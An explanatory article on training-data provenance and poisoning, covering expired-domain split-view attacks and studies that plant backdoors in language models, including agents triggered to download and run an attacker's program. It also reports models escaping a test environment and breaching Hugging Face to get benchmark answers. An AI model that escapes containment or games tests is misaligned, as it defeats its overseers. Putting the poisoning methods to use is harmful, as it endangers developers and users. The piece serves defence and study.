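# Data provenance and dataset poisoning in the AI supply chain

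## How training data reaches a model and who controls it on the way

Training data is the text, images, code and recorded human judgements from which a machine-learning model learns. Developers of large models rarely make all of it themselves. They copy it from websites, download it from public repositories, buy it from specialist firms and generate some of it with other models. Everyone who handles the data is part of the AI supply chain, and many of them could change what the model learns.

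Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Sometimes the aim is to give the model a general slant on a subject. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because they do not include the trigger.

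To poison a model through its training data, an attacker has to get the poison into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a large body of research had assumed the attacker could already modify the data. They found that an attacker could do so for ten popular datasets, but saw no sign that anyone had.

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who has held it and what they did to it. A chain of custody is a narrower record that lists, in order, the parties who controlled a dataset and the dates on which control passed. An ownership epoch is a period in which one party continuously controls a domain, account name or dataset. A web address can look the same for fifteen years but span three ownership epochs, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from people treating those three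 epochs as one.

### One dataset, from upload to download

DataComp CommonPool is a good dataset to follow because its makers published how they built it. Researchers released this collection of 12.8 billion captioned images in April 2023 for training models that connect pictures with text. Hong, Hutson and colleagues mapped the parties who handle it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), and downloaded a random 0.1% of it two years after its release.

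The person who uploads an image is often not the person who made it. The uploader may also write the alt text, a description for readers who cannot see the picture, which later serves as the caption. The image or the alt text can change afterwards, and nobody further down the supply chain would be told, because the people who make and upload images mostly do not know that they are supplying anyone. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort the parties into data creators, hosts, aggregators and users, and note that creators and hosts may not know that a dataset includes their material.

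The site host decides what the server sends when somebody requests the image, and can send different things to different people. Hong and colleagues found a mild version of this, in which some addresses refused the download script but showed the picture normally when a person opened them. A reviewer who spot-checks links by hand may therefore see something other than what the script collects. Whoever holds the domain name also controls the site, and if the holder stops paying for the registration, anyone can take over the name. For each dataset they priced, Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of the data would cost less than $60 a year. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, warns that developers may keep trusting such servers and downloading data from them.

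The archiver handles the data next. CommonPool's makers took their links from the 2014 to 2022 archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. An archiver could tamper with its stored copies, but it can also change the data without ill intent, for example by adjusting how it removes duplicates. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) observes that such changes come without a new version number and enter the dataset unnoticed unless somebody recorded the state of the source at the time.

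The curators, who compile the dataset, have the most control over it. CommonPool's curators extracted image addresses and alt text, removed duplicates and downloaded 16.8 billion images. They then filtered out sexual and toxic material, marked faces for blurring, and removed further duplicates, along with images that overlapped with test sets, which left the 12.8 billion. A dishonest curator could add, drop or relabel almost anything. Curators can also miss a lot by accident, because no one looks at every item in a dataset this large. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces, even though faces are a specific and familiar target. A poisoned image that looked ordinary would probably have passed every filter.

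The curators published a table. Each row holds an image's address, its caption and some metadata, including a hash of the image. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. The table sits on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing datasets and models. Whoever controls the publishing account could replace the table, as could the platform's staff or an intruder. Intrusion is a realistic possibility. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure in search of benchmark answers. A user who had kept a hash of the earlier table would notice a replacement, but someone downloading the table for the first time would have nothing to compare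 it with.

The last party with control over the data before it reaches the developer is whoever maintains the download tool. To obtain CommonPool, a user runs a script that visits each address and fetches whatever is there that day. The script's defaults determine whether it blurs faces, whether it obeys a site's request not to be crawled, and whether it compares each image with its hash. Only a few tools do this work. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that appeared in several image datasets, logged the requests for a year, and found that 77% of the traffic carried an identifying string written into one program, img2dataset. A fault or a malicious update in such a program would reach most of the people who build datasets this way.

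Links can stop working or lead to different images between the curators' download and the user's. In March 2023 every CommonPool link worked, because the curators had dropped those that did not. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed. Of those 2.7 million failures, 1.5 million were on sites from which no images arrived. The script logs an error when a link fails, but a different picture at a working address produces no error unless the tool checks the hash.

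### Inside the developer, and the labelling firms

A collection like CommonPool is used for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. At this stage the developer's own staff are the custodians, and they filter, mix and reformat the data they have downloaded. Even small technical settings can matter. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a changed routing or retry rule, which can alter what ends up in the training set while the sources and the training code stay the same. Only the developer can notice such a change, and only if it keeps good logs.

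The model is then fine-tuned on much smaller datasets that shape particular behaviour. Some contain instructions paired with good answers. Others contain preference data, in which people rank several answers so that the model learns to produce the kind that ranks higher. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately because different people can tamper with them. Those who compile the pairs can tamper with instruction data, while preference data is exposed to the evaluators who rank the answers and to whoever trains the reward model, a second model that learns to imitate the rankings.

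Those evaluators usually work for a labelling firm. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports a privacy group's figure of more than 900,000 freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on documents and interviews obtained by the news site 404 Media, describes projects with over 10,000 contractors, some of whom were removed for passing off AI output as their own judgement. Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. The motive seems to have been boredom, but a contractor who wanted to do harm would have the same access.

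Contractors audit one another's work and are told to avoid detection software and judge the overall pattern. Warning signs include repetitive phrasing and unusually fast turnaround. These checks are good at finding people who cut corners, but someone who worked at a normal pace and gave bad rankings only on one narrow subject would be much harder to spot.

A single labelling firm can also supply several developers. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The concern was exposure of data, not alteration. But The Next Web (2026) noted that the firm is part of several companies' data pipelines at once. An intruder who could write to its files as well as read them might reach all of those companies through one break-in.

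Developers also fine-tune on public datasets, which are themselves built from other datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets and used AI agents to read the documentation and work out what each had drawn on. The search led to 430 datasets and 971 links in which one dataset drew on another. Mathematics datasets were on average nearly three generations deep. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had not included the test, but the questions came in with upstream data. Poisoned data could also spread this way, and people using the downstream datasets would have no more reason to look for it.

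For models that act on websites, poisoning may begin before any training data is recorded. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers attacks on the environment in which developers record example actions, as well as on the fine-tuning data itself and the model that a developer starts from. Users can also be a source of training data, because conversations with a released model can be used to train its successor (consumer ChatGPT plans allow this unless the user opts out).

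### Three ways to distribute a dataset

What a later change can do depends heavily on the form in which the dataset goes out.

A link list, such as CommonPool's table, contains only addresses, so each user has to download the contents separately. Publishers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images behind LAION-5B, an earlier list of five billion, take up several hundred terabytes. The content at an address can change while the list stays the same, so two people who download the same dataset a year apart may get different data. Whoever controls a host on the list can change its part of the dataset for as long as people keep downloading it.

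A periodic snapshot is a stored copy of many pages, made over a known period. English Wikipedia starts one on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one that ran from 7 to 20 August and covered 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Everyone who downloads that release should get the same bytes, and someone who takes over a site in September cannot change the copy in it. The snapshot is vulnerable during capture, because a false edit that is on a page when the crawler copies it stays in the release even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. After capture, whoever stores the copies is responsible for them, and that may be more than one party. Common Crawl put its April 2026 archive on Hugging Face as well as on its usual Amazon storage.

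In the third form, used for many fine-tuning datasets, the publisher uploads the examples themselves as a fixed set of files. Later changes to the original websites don't affect the dataset, but whoever controls the publisher's account can replace the files without changing the dataset's name. Users can avoid receiving replaced files by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its fingerprint instead of whatever the name now points to. Pinning doesn't protect against poison that was already in the files when they were uploaded.

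Real datasets mix these forms. CommonPool is a list of links that its curators extracted from snapshots and published as a file. A user who pins the file fixes the addresses and captions, but the pictures at those addresses can still change.

### Unchanged, authentic, permitted, harmless

People who ask whether a dataset is "trusted" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

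Comparing hashes shows whether data has changed since the original hash was taken. It can't detect earlier changes, and a mismatch doesn't prove that a change was malicious. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, with later downloads and found that about 175 million images had changed by April 2022. They looked into a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing that appeared malicious. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes.

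It is harder to check whether the stated origin is true. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file, but not that the holder was right about its contents. A labelling firm could sign a file of "human" judgements in good faith when some of its contractors had used a chatbot. An institution's web address can also mislead. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, asks whether a university that offers a dataset on its website made it or merely hosts it for outsiders, and who can upload there. Attackers can also target the provenance record, as Batzolis and colleagues note, since anyone who can edit it can disguise poisoned data.

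Legal permission to use data is not evidence that the data is safe, and it can cover less than it seems to. CommonPool's licence allows commercial use, but it applies to the table of links and captions, not the images, and the curators intended the dataset for academic research.

A file can have a matching hash, a valid signature and a permissive licence and still contain harmful or poisoned data. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and no one had needed to tamper with the dataset for that to happen. Sherman argues that encryption and access controls, the standard protections for stored data, do not properly address poisoning, which calls for filtering the data itself. These controls keep unauthorised people away from the files, but poisoned examples can come in through authorised channels.

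An invented case shows how time affects all four. In year one, a company's reviewers download 500,000 photographs of road signs from a list of links, check a sample, read the licences and approve the dataset by name. In year two, a hobbyist whose website hosts 4,000 of the photographs sells the site. In year three, a second team finds the approval on file and runs the download script again. The list matches its old hash and every link works, but the site's new owner has replaced 300 of the photographs.

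The reviewers correctly assessed the photographs that were on the site when the hobbyist owned it. The second team downloaded photographs from after the sale, which nobody has reviewed and which the old permissions may not cover. If the company had kept the year-one files, the second team could have used those. If it had kept a hash of each photograph, the team could have identified the 300 that no longer matched. Without the files or the hashes, someone would have needed to know that the site changed hands in year two and compare that date with the date of the approval.

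## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

The 300 replaced photographs in the road-sign example make up 0.06% of the dataset. Whether so few could change a model depends partly on whether their number matters more than the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If a backdoor needs a certain poison rate, larger datasets are safer because the attacker has to supply more poisoned examples. If it needs a certain number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset gives no such protection and may even help the attacker, since it draws on more sources, any of which could supply the few hundred examples needed.

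Researchers used to assume that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (a number that training adjusts), so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. One earlier pretraining experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. At that rate, an attacker would have to get about 260 million poisoned tokens into the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, which is a lot of text to plant unnoticed.

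### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grew. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

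The researchers used a simple backdoor, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to study at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests will answer them with or without a trigger.

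The attack's score was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, when the model wrote with the trigger rather than without it. A rise of more than 50 counted as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally received, and 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the poison rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest.

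In follow-up experiments that took less compute, the team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also gave the same poisoned data to copies of Pythia saved at different points in its original training. The latest copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest, but all of them learned the backdoor equally fast.

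A model learns in steps, and at each step it processes a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters once. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when a batch contained a lot of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to adjust its parameters in response to poison a certain number of separate times, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to achieve any given success rate when the dataset is a hundred times larger. If success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker would need a hundred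 times as many. They caution that many formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the tested range.

The 250 documents were enough for one behaviour, with documents of a particular length and one set of training choices, and the number needed can differ in other cases. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number of examples needed for the German backdoor to work 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

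A plausible reason extra clean data makes so little difference is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. With more of it, the model learns more about everything else, but nothing that contradicts what it learned about the trigger from the poisoned data.

### Backdoors in a model that has had further training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in models immediately after pretraining. Before releasing a model, developers also post-train it, fine-tuning it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. A backdoor that post-training removes is of little use to an attacker.

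The team tried a small version of post-training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew what they had planted and trained directly against it, which a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists could do only by luck.

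Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more realistic test. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The model first imitated good examples, then learned from preference data, and finally practised tasks with a reward for correct commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

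The backdoor survived at a poison rate of 0.1%. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 50.9% on a single try. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems reasonable for this kind of attack, but the 92.7% figure overstates the chance that any one request goes wrong.

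Success depended heavily on the type of trigger. When a rare string of characters replaced the file path, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries fell to 10.5%, and the success rate on a single try fell to 1.8%. If every prompt carried the same 1.8% risk, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes.

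The way the poisoned documents were written mattered just as much. With the same poison rate and file-path trigger, one of the two styles tested reached 92.7% in the largest model, while the other reached 3.2%. Any estimate of how much poison is enough therefore depends on the skill of whoever writes the poison.

The poisoned models looked normal in other respects. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. After post-training, they did about as well as the clean model on ordinary command-line tasks, and without the trigger they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

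Post-training made the backdoor easier to trigger. In the largest model, the 32-try success rate with the file-path trigger averaged 30.2% before post-training, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, which taught the model that format, and hardly changed in the next two stages.

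Hu and colleagues then lowered the poison rate to 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 documents. They tested this rate only on the largest model with the rare-string trigger, in a single training run. The agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. In a run with twenty times as much poison, it did so on only 0.8% of prompts, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. The backdoor can therefore still have a weak effect at this poison rate, but one run is little evidence of how strong the effect would usually be.

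Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across the three model sizes, and the attack failed every time. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because the documents in these runs were much shorter. They average about 200 tokens, so 250 of them hold only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The behaviour Hu and colleagues tried to implant was also more complicated, and it had to survive post-training.

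Their experiments do not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this kind of backdoor. In the main experiment, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so both stayed the same across model sizes. The amount of text varied in some extra runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs, and repeated runs with identical settings differed widely, so it's hard to draw conclusions from the pattern.

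### Planted preferences in larger models

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger at a 0.1% poison rate, the attack's success rate after post-training rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison.

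The researchers mainly studied whether comments on public web pages can reach training data, but they also trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters to see what such comments would do. The poison favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and used no trigger. To measure its effect, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in having the company names swapped, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no overall preference would favour each company in about 50% of pairs.

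After pretraining on data that was 0.1% poisoned, the largest model favored the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model, a shift of 19 points. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced that shift to 2.6 points, about 14% of its original size. In the smallest model, the same tuning reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of its original size.

The results probably disagree because the planted behaviours differ. Hu and colleagues' backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears, so clean post-training rarely changes it. A preference between two well-known companies can affect answers to ordinary questions, which instruction tuning also changes. The tuning could therefore weaken the preference unintentionally, perhaps more thoroughly in a larger model that learns faster from the new examples. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting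 both behaviours in the same models.

The experiments also differ in scale and training. Graf and colleagues' largest model is about a third the size of Hu and colleagues' largest. Graf and colleagues used only one stage of post-training, and they gave bigger models more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

The studies also measure the effects of poisoning differently. Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works can reveal a weak backdoor. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences shows a model's general leaning, but not how often the model would express it in conversation. The results from Hu and colleagues follow the same trend when only single tries are counted (0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%), so the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement on its own.

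Graf and colleagues did not set out to test whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data, but their results bear on the question. Their 65-million-parameter model trained on roughly 2.6 billion tokens and their 709-million-parameter model on roughly 28 billion, so a 0.1% poisoning rate in the small model and a 0.01% rate in the larger one both come to somewhat under 3 million poisoned tokens. Despite the tenfold difference in share, the shifts after pretraining were about the same, at 18.6 points in the small model and 17.6 in the larger one. At a tenth of those doses, the shifts were again similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points.

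This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, even when the behaviour has no rare trigger and the clean text contains competing material about the same companies. If so, a lack of contradicting examples can't fully explain why a fixed number works. Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example, which would make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

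### False medical information

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US health agency's summary (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The dataset was The Pile, a large public collection of text. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, the smallest harmful amount of false information was 0.001% of the training data.

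*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that at this dose harmful completions rose by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts meant to provoke them. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, as with Hu and colleagues' models. The dose was about six times the share of 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, and the effect was much less dramatic than a model producing gibberish. But a small increase in wrong medical answers could do more damage, because users would notice gibberish.

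Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compared the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter is only possible where someone has already recorded the facts, and it would not protect against a backdoor in an agent's commands.

### Trying to outnumber the poison

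Official advice from before these experiments recommends adding clean data. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI and other partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, suggests increasing the amount of non-malicious data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. It suggests creating slight variations of existing examples as one way to do this. The advice applies only when there are few poisoned examples.

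Souly and colleagues' results are strong evidence against relying on clean data to dilute poisoned data. Their largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. In fine-tuning, making the dataset a hundred times larger made hardly any difference. Limiting the advice to cases with few poisoned documents doesn't help, because 250 documents is already a small number in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Poisoning with 100 documents failed, so some doses are too small to work, but adding clean data did little to raise the number needed.

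Creating variations of existing examples may even backfire, because a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will create more poisoned ones too.

Clean data can weaken a backdoor when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with around 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared. Further clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, though slowly. In a normal pretraining run, however, the poison is scattered throughout the data, and a developer who could find it all and move it to the beginning could delete it instead.

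A developer could still keep the most trusted data for the end of training. Many already do something similar in a phase called midtraining, which gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives midtraining. Their post-training came last and used only clean data, but the file-path backdoor survived it.

The number of documents that one party could have supplied is a better guide to what an organisation should check than that party's share of the dataset. In a large corpus, a website with 250 pages would be far too small to appear in any summary of sources. But someone who took over the site before its pages were downloaded could have supplied all 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

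### Frontier models and subtler behaviours

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that researchers followed through a full post-training pipeline had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more text. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier with scale, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same while the number of places to plant them grows. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Both claims are extrapolations, and Graf and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt them, at least for planted opinions.

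Earlier work on persistence is inconclusive. Souly and colleagues point to one experiment in which backdoors that trigger gibberish survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining. Direct tests take a lot of computing power. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and a frontier-scale experiment would need many runs of a much larger model.

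Even less is known about complicated behaviours. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are all easy to describe and recognise. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds a different, inconspicuous security flaw to each program it works on. The model would have to learn a general behaviour and adapt it to code it has never seen. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such behaviours need more poisoned data, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether they would last through post-training as well as simpler ones do.

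## Datasets published as lists of links, and domains that change hands

If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and take over the site without breaking into it. If a dataset consists of links and includes pictures from that site, the new owner controls what later users download from those links. Split-view poisoning exploits this by changing the content behind a dataset's links after the dataset is compiled, so later users receive different content.

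Suppose that in 2021 a program compiling a dataset finds a photograph on a small orchard's website and records the image file's address and the caption, "apples in a basket". The orchard closes in 2023 and lets its domain lapse, and for some months the link fails. In 2024 a stranger registers the domain and puts a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset in 2025 gets the stranger's picture with the orchard's caption, even though the list hasn't changed since 2021.

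A domain's new owner can't alter the caption or add links to the list. But the list is public, so anyone can see which domains are worth buying. The new owner also doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because every download made while they own the domain fetches the new content.

The relevant domain is the one that hosts the image file. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that compilers' programs record the file's address and ignore the address of the page where the picture appeared. The two can be on different domains. For example, a blogger may renew a domain for twenty years while the blog's pictures sit on a photo host that went out of business.

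*LAION-5B* (2022) acknowledges that the dataset's compilers have no control over the linked content, which it describes as "out of our reach". It also presents publishing only links as an advantage, because people who find a sensitive picture of themselves can ask the website to delete it, and it then drops out of the dataset automatically. The same arrangement lets the next holder of the domain put something else at the same address.

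### Names on lease

In the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to find the server behind a name, holders lease domains for short terms and must keep renewing them. Some holders let a name lapse on purpose, and others forget to pay.

A domain name looks the same after it changes hands, and existing links still point to it. A row in a dataset gives a picture's address but doesn't identify who held the domain when the compiler accepted the picture. Criminals have exploited trust in domains' previous holders for years by re-registering the domains of defunct banks, taking over email addresses attached to lapsed domains, and serving malware from domains that other websites relied on for code.

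A secure connection doesn't reveal a change of owner either. Its certificate shows that the server currently controls the domain name, and a new owner can get a certificate like anyone else. Carlini and colleagues did so for the expired domains they bought.

### What was for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of the content in each of ten datasets was hosted on domains that anyone could register. They looked up every domain from data centres in two places, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if at least one registrar offered it in August. They excluded domains held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

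A domain that had expired and been registered by a new owner before May 2022 would have appeared normal in the lookups, so the count includes only expired domains that no one had yet re-registered.

The researchers then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table gives their figures, including those for three 2023 datasets they added in a later version. The last column multiplies the share for sale by the size of the dataset.

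| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share for sale at $1,000 (at least) | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
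| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of their content on expired domains, because the domain registrations have had more time to lapse. COYO-700M is an exception, with a larger share than CC-3M, which is four years older.

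Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, and an attacker can buy a larger share of them for the same money. But the same money buys control of more images in a large recent dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could control about 190 photographs in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, but about 230,000 images in LAION-2B-en. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as the experiments on language models suggest, the large recent lists are more exposed.

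In LAION-400M, the 0.01% that an attacker could control for $60 a year comes to about 41,000 images.

Downloading a dataset as soon as it comes out doesn't avoid the problem. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. The compilers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, so the domains behind the earliest ones had time to expire before the list was published.

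### Who still downloads old lists

A lapsed domain matters only if people still download data from it, and users of a 2010 dataset might share old copies instead. To check whether people were still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request for a year from August 2022.

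About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for images in that dataset. These conditions reduced the count for CC-3M from 2,401 addresses a month to 64.

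Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned. The visitors mostly requested images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so it's hard to think of a reason to follow it other than downloading the dataset.

The true number is probably higher, because the test excludes users who split the download between several machines. It also excludes anyone who downloads only part of a list, as most users of the billion-image datasets do. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, is a smaller collection drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, so a replaced picture in the larger list could reach people who have never used that list directly.

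The researchers did not poison any data. Their server returned "not found" for every image request. They also posted a notice on each site offering to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody wrote to ask for a domain back.

### Can replaced pictures change a model?

Whoever buys a domain controls the images but not the captions. Earlier attacks on models that learn from captioned images assumed control of both and used datasets of around 3 million images. Carlini and colleagues tested control of the images alone on LAION-400M, changing only their own copy of the data. They trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns which texts go with which images.

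The researchers could replace images but not write captions, so they looked for existing captions that suited their purpose. They chose ten object categories, such as apples, and for each one found 1,000 images with captions that mentioned the object, all on domains that were available to buy. They replaced all 1,000 with copies of a single unrelated image to make the model classify that image as the object. In a second test, they paired harmless images with captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe, to make a content filter reject those images.

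The misclassification attack worked for 60% of the chosen images, and the unsafe-label attack worked for at least 90%. Each image required 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Buying the domains for each set of ten images would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

These percentages are rough because each comes from ten images in a single training run. The researchers ran all twenty attacks in the same model to save computing time, so the poison in that run came to as many as 20,000 images, still only about 0.005% of the data. Each attack also targeted a single picture, so the test provides little evidence about whether an attacker in this position could plant a general bias, or a backdoor that works on any image with a trigger in it.

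### Looking for real attacks

Anyone could have done this years before the study, so Carlini and colleagues searched for domains where both the images and the ownership had changed since the dataset's release. Neither change alone is strong evidence of an attack, because websites often replace images and domains change hands for ordinary reasons. To detect changes in ownership, they used the last purchase date in whois, the public register of domain holders.

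The researchers had the original CC-3M images, so they could compare them directly with the current ones. They looked for pictures that no longer resembled the originals, and among domains with more than ten images, only one showed both signs. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. The squatter presumably wanted clicks, but people who downloaded the dataset would have received advertisements paired with the old captions.

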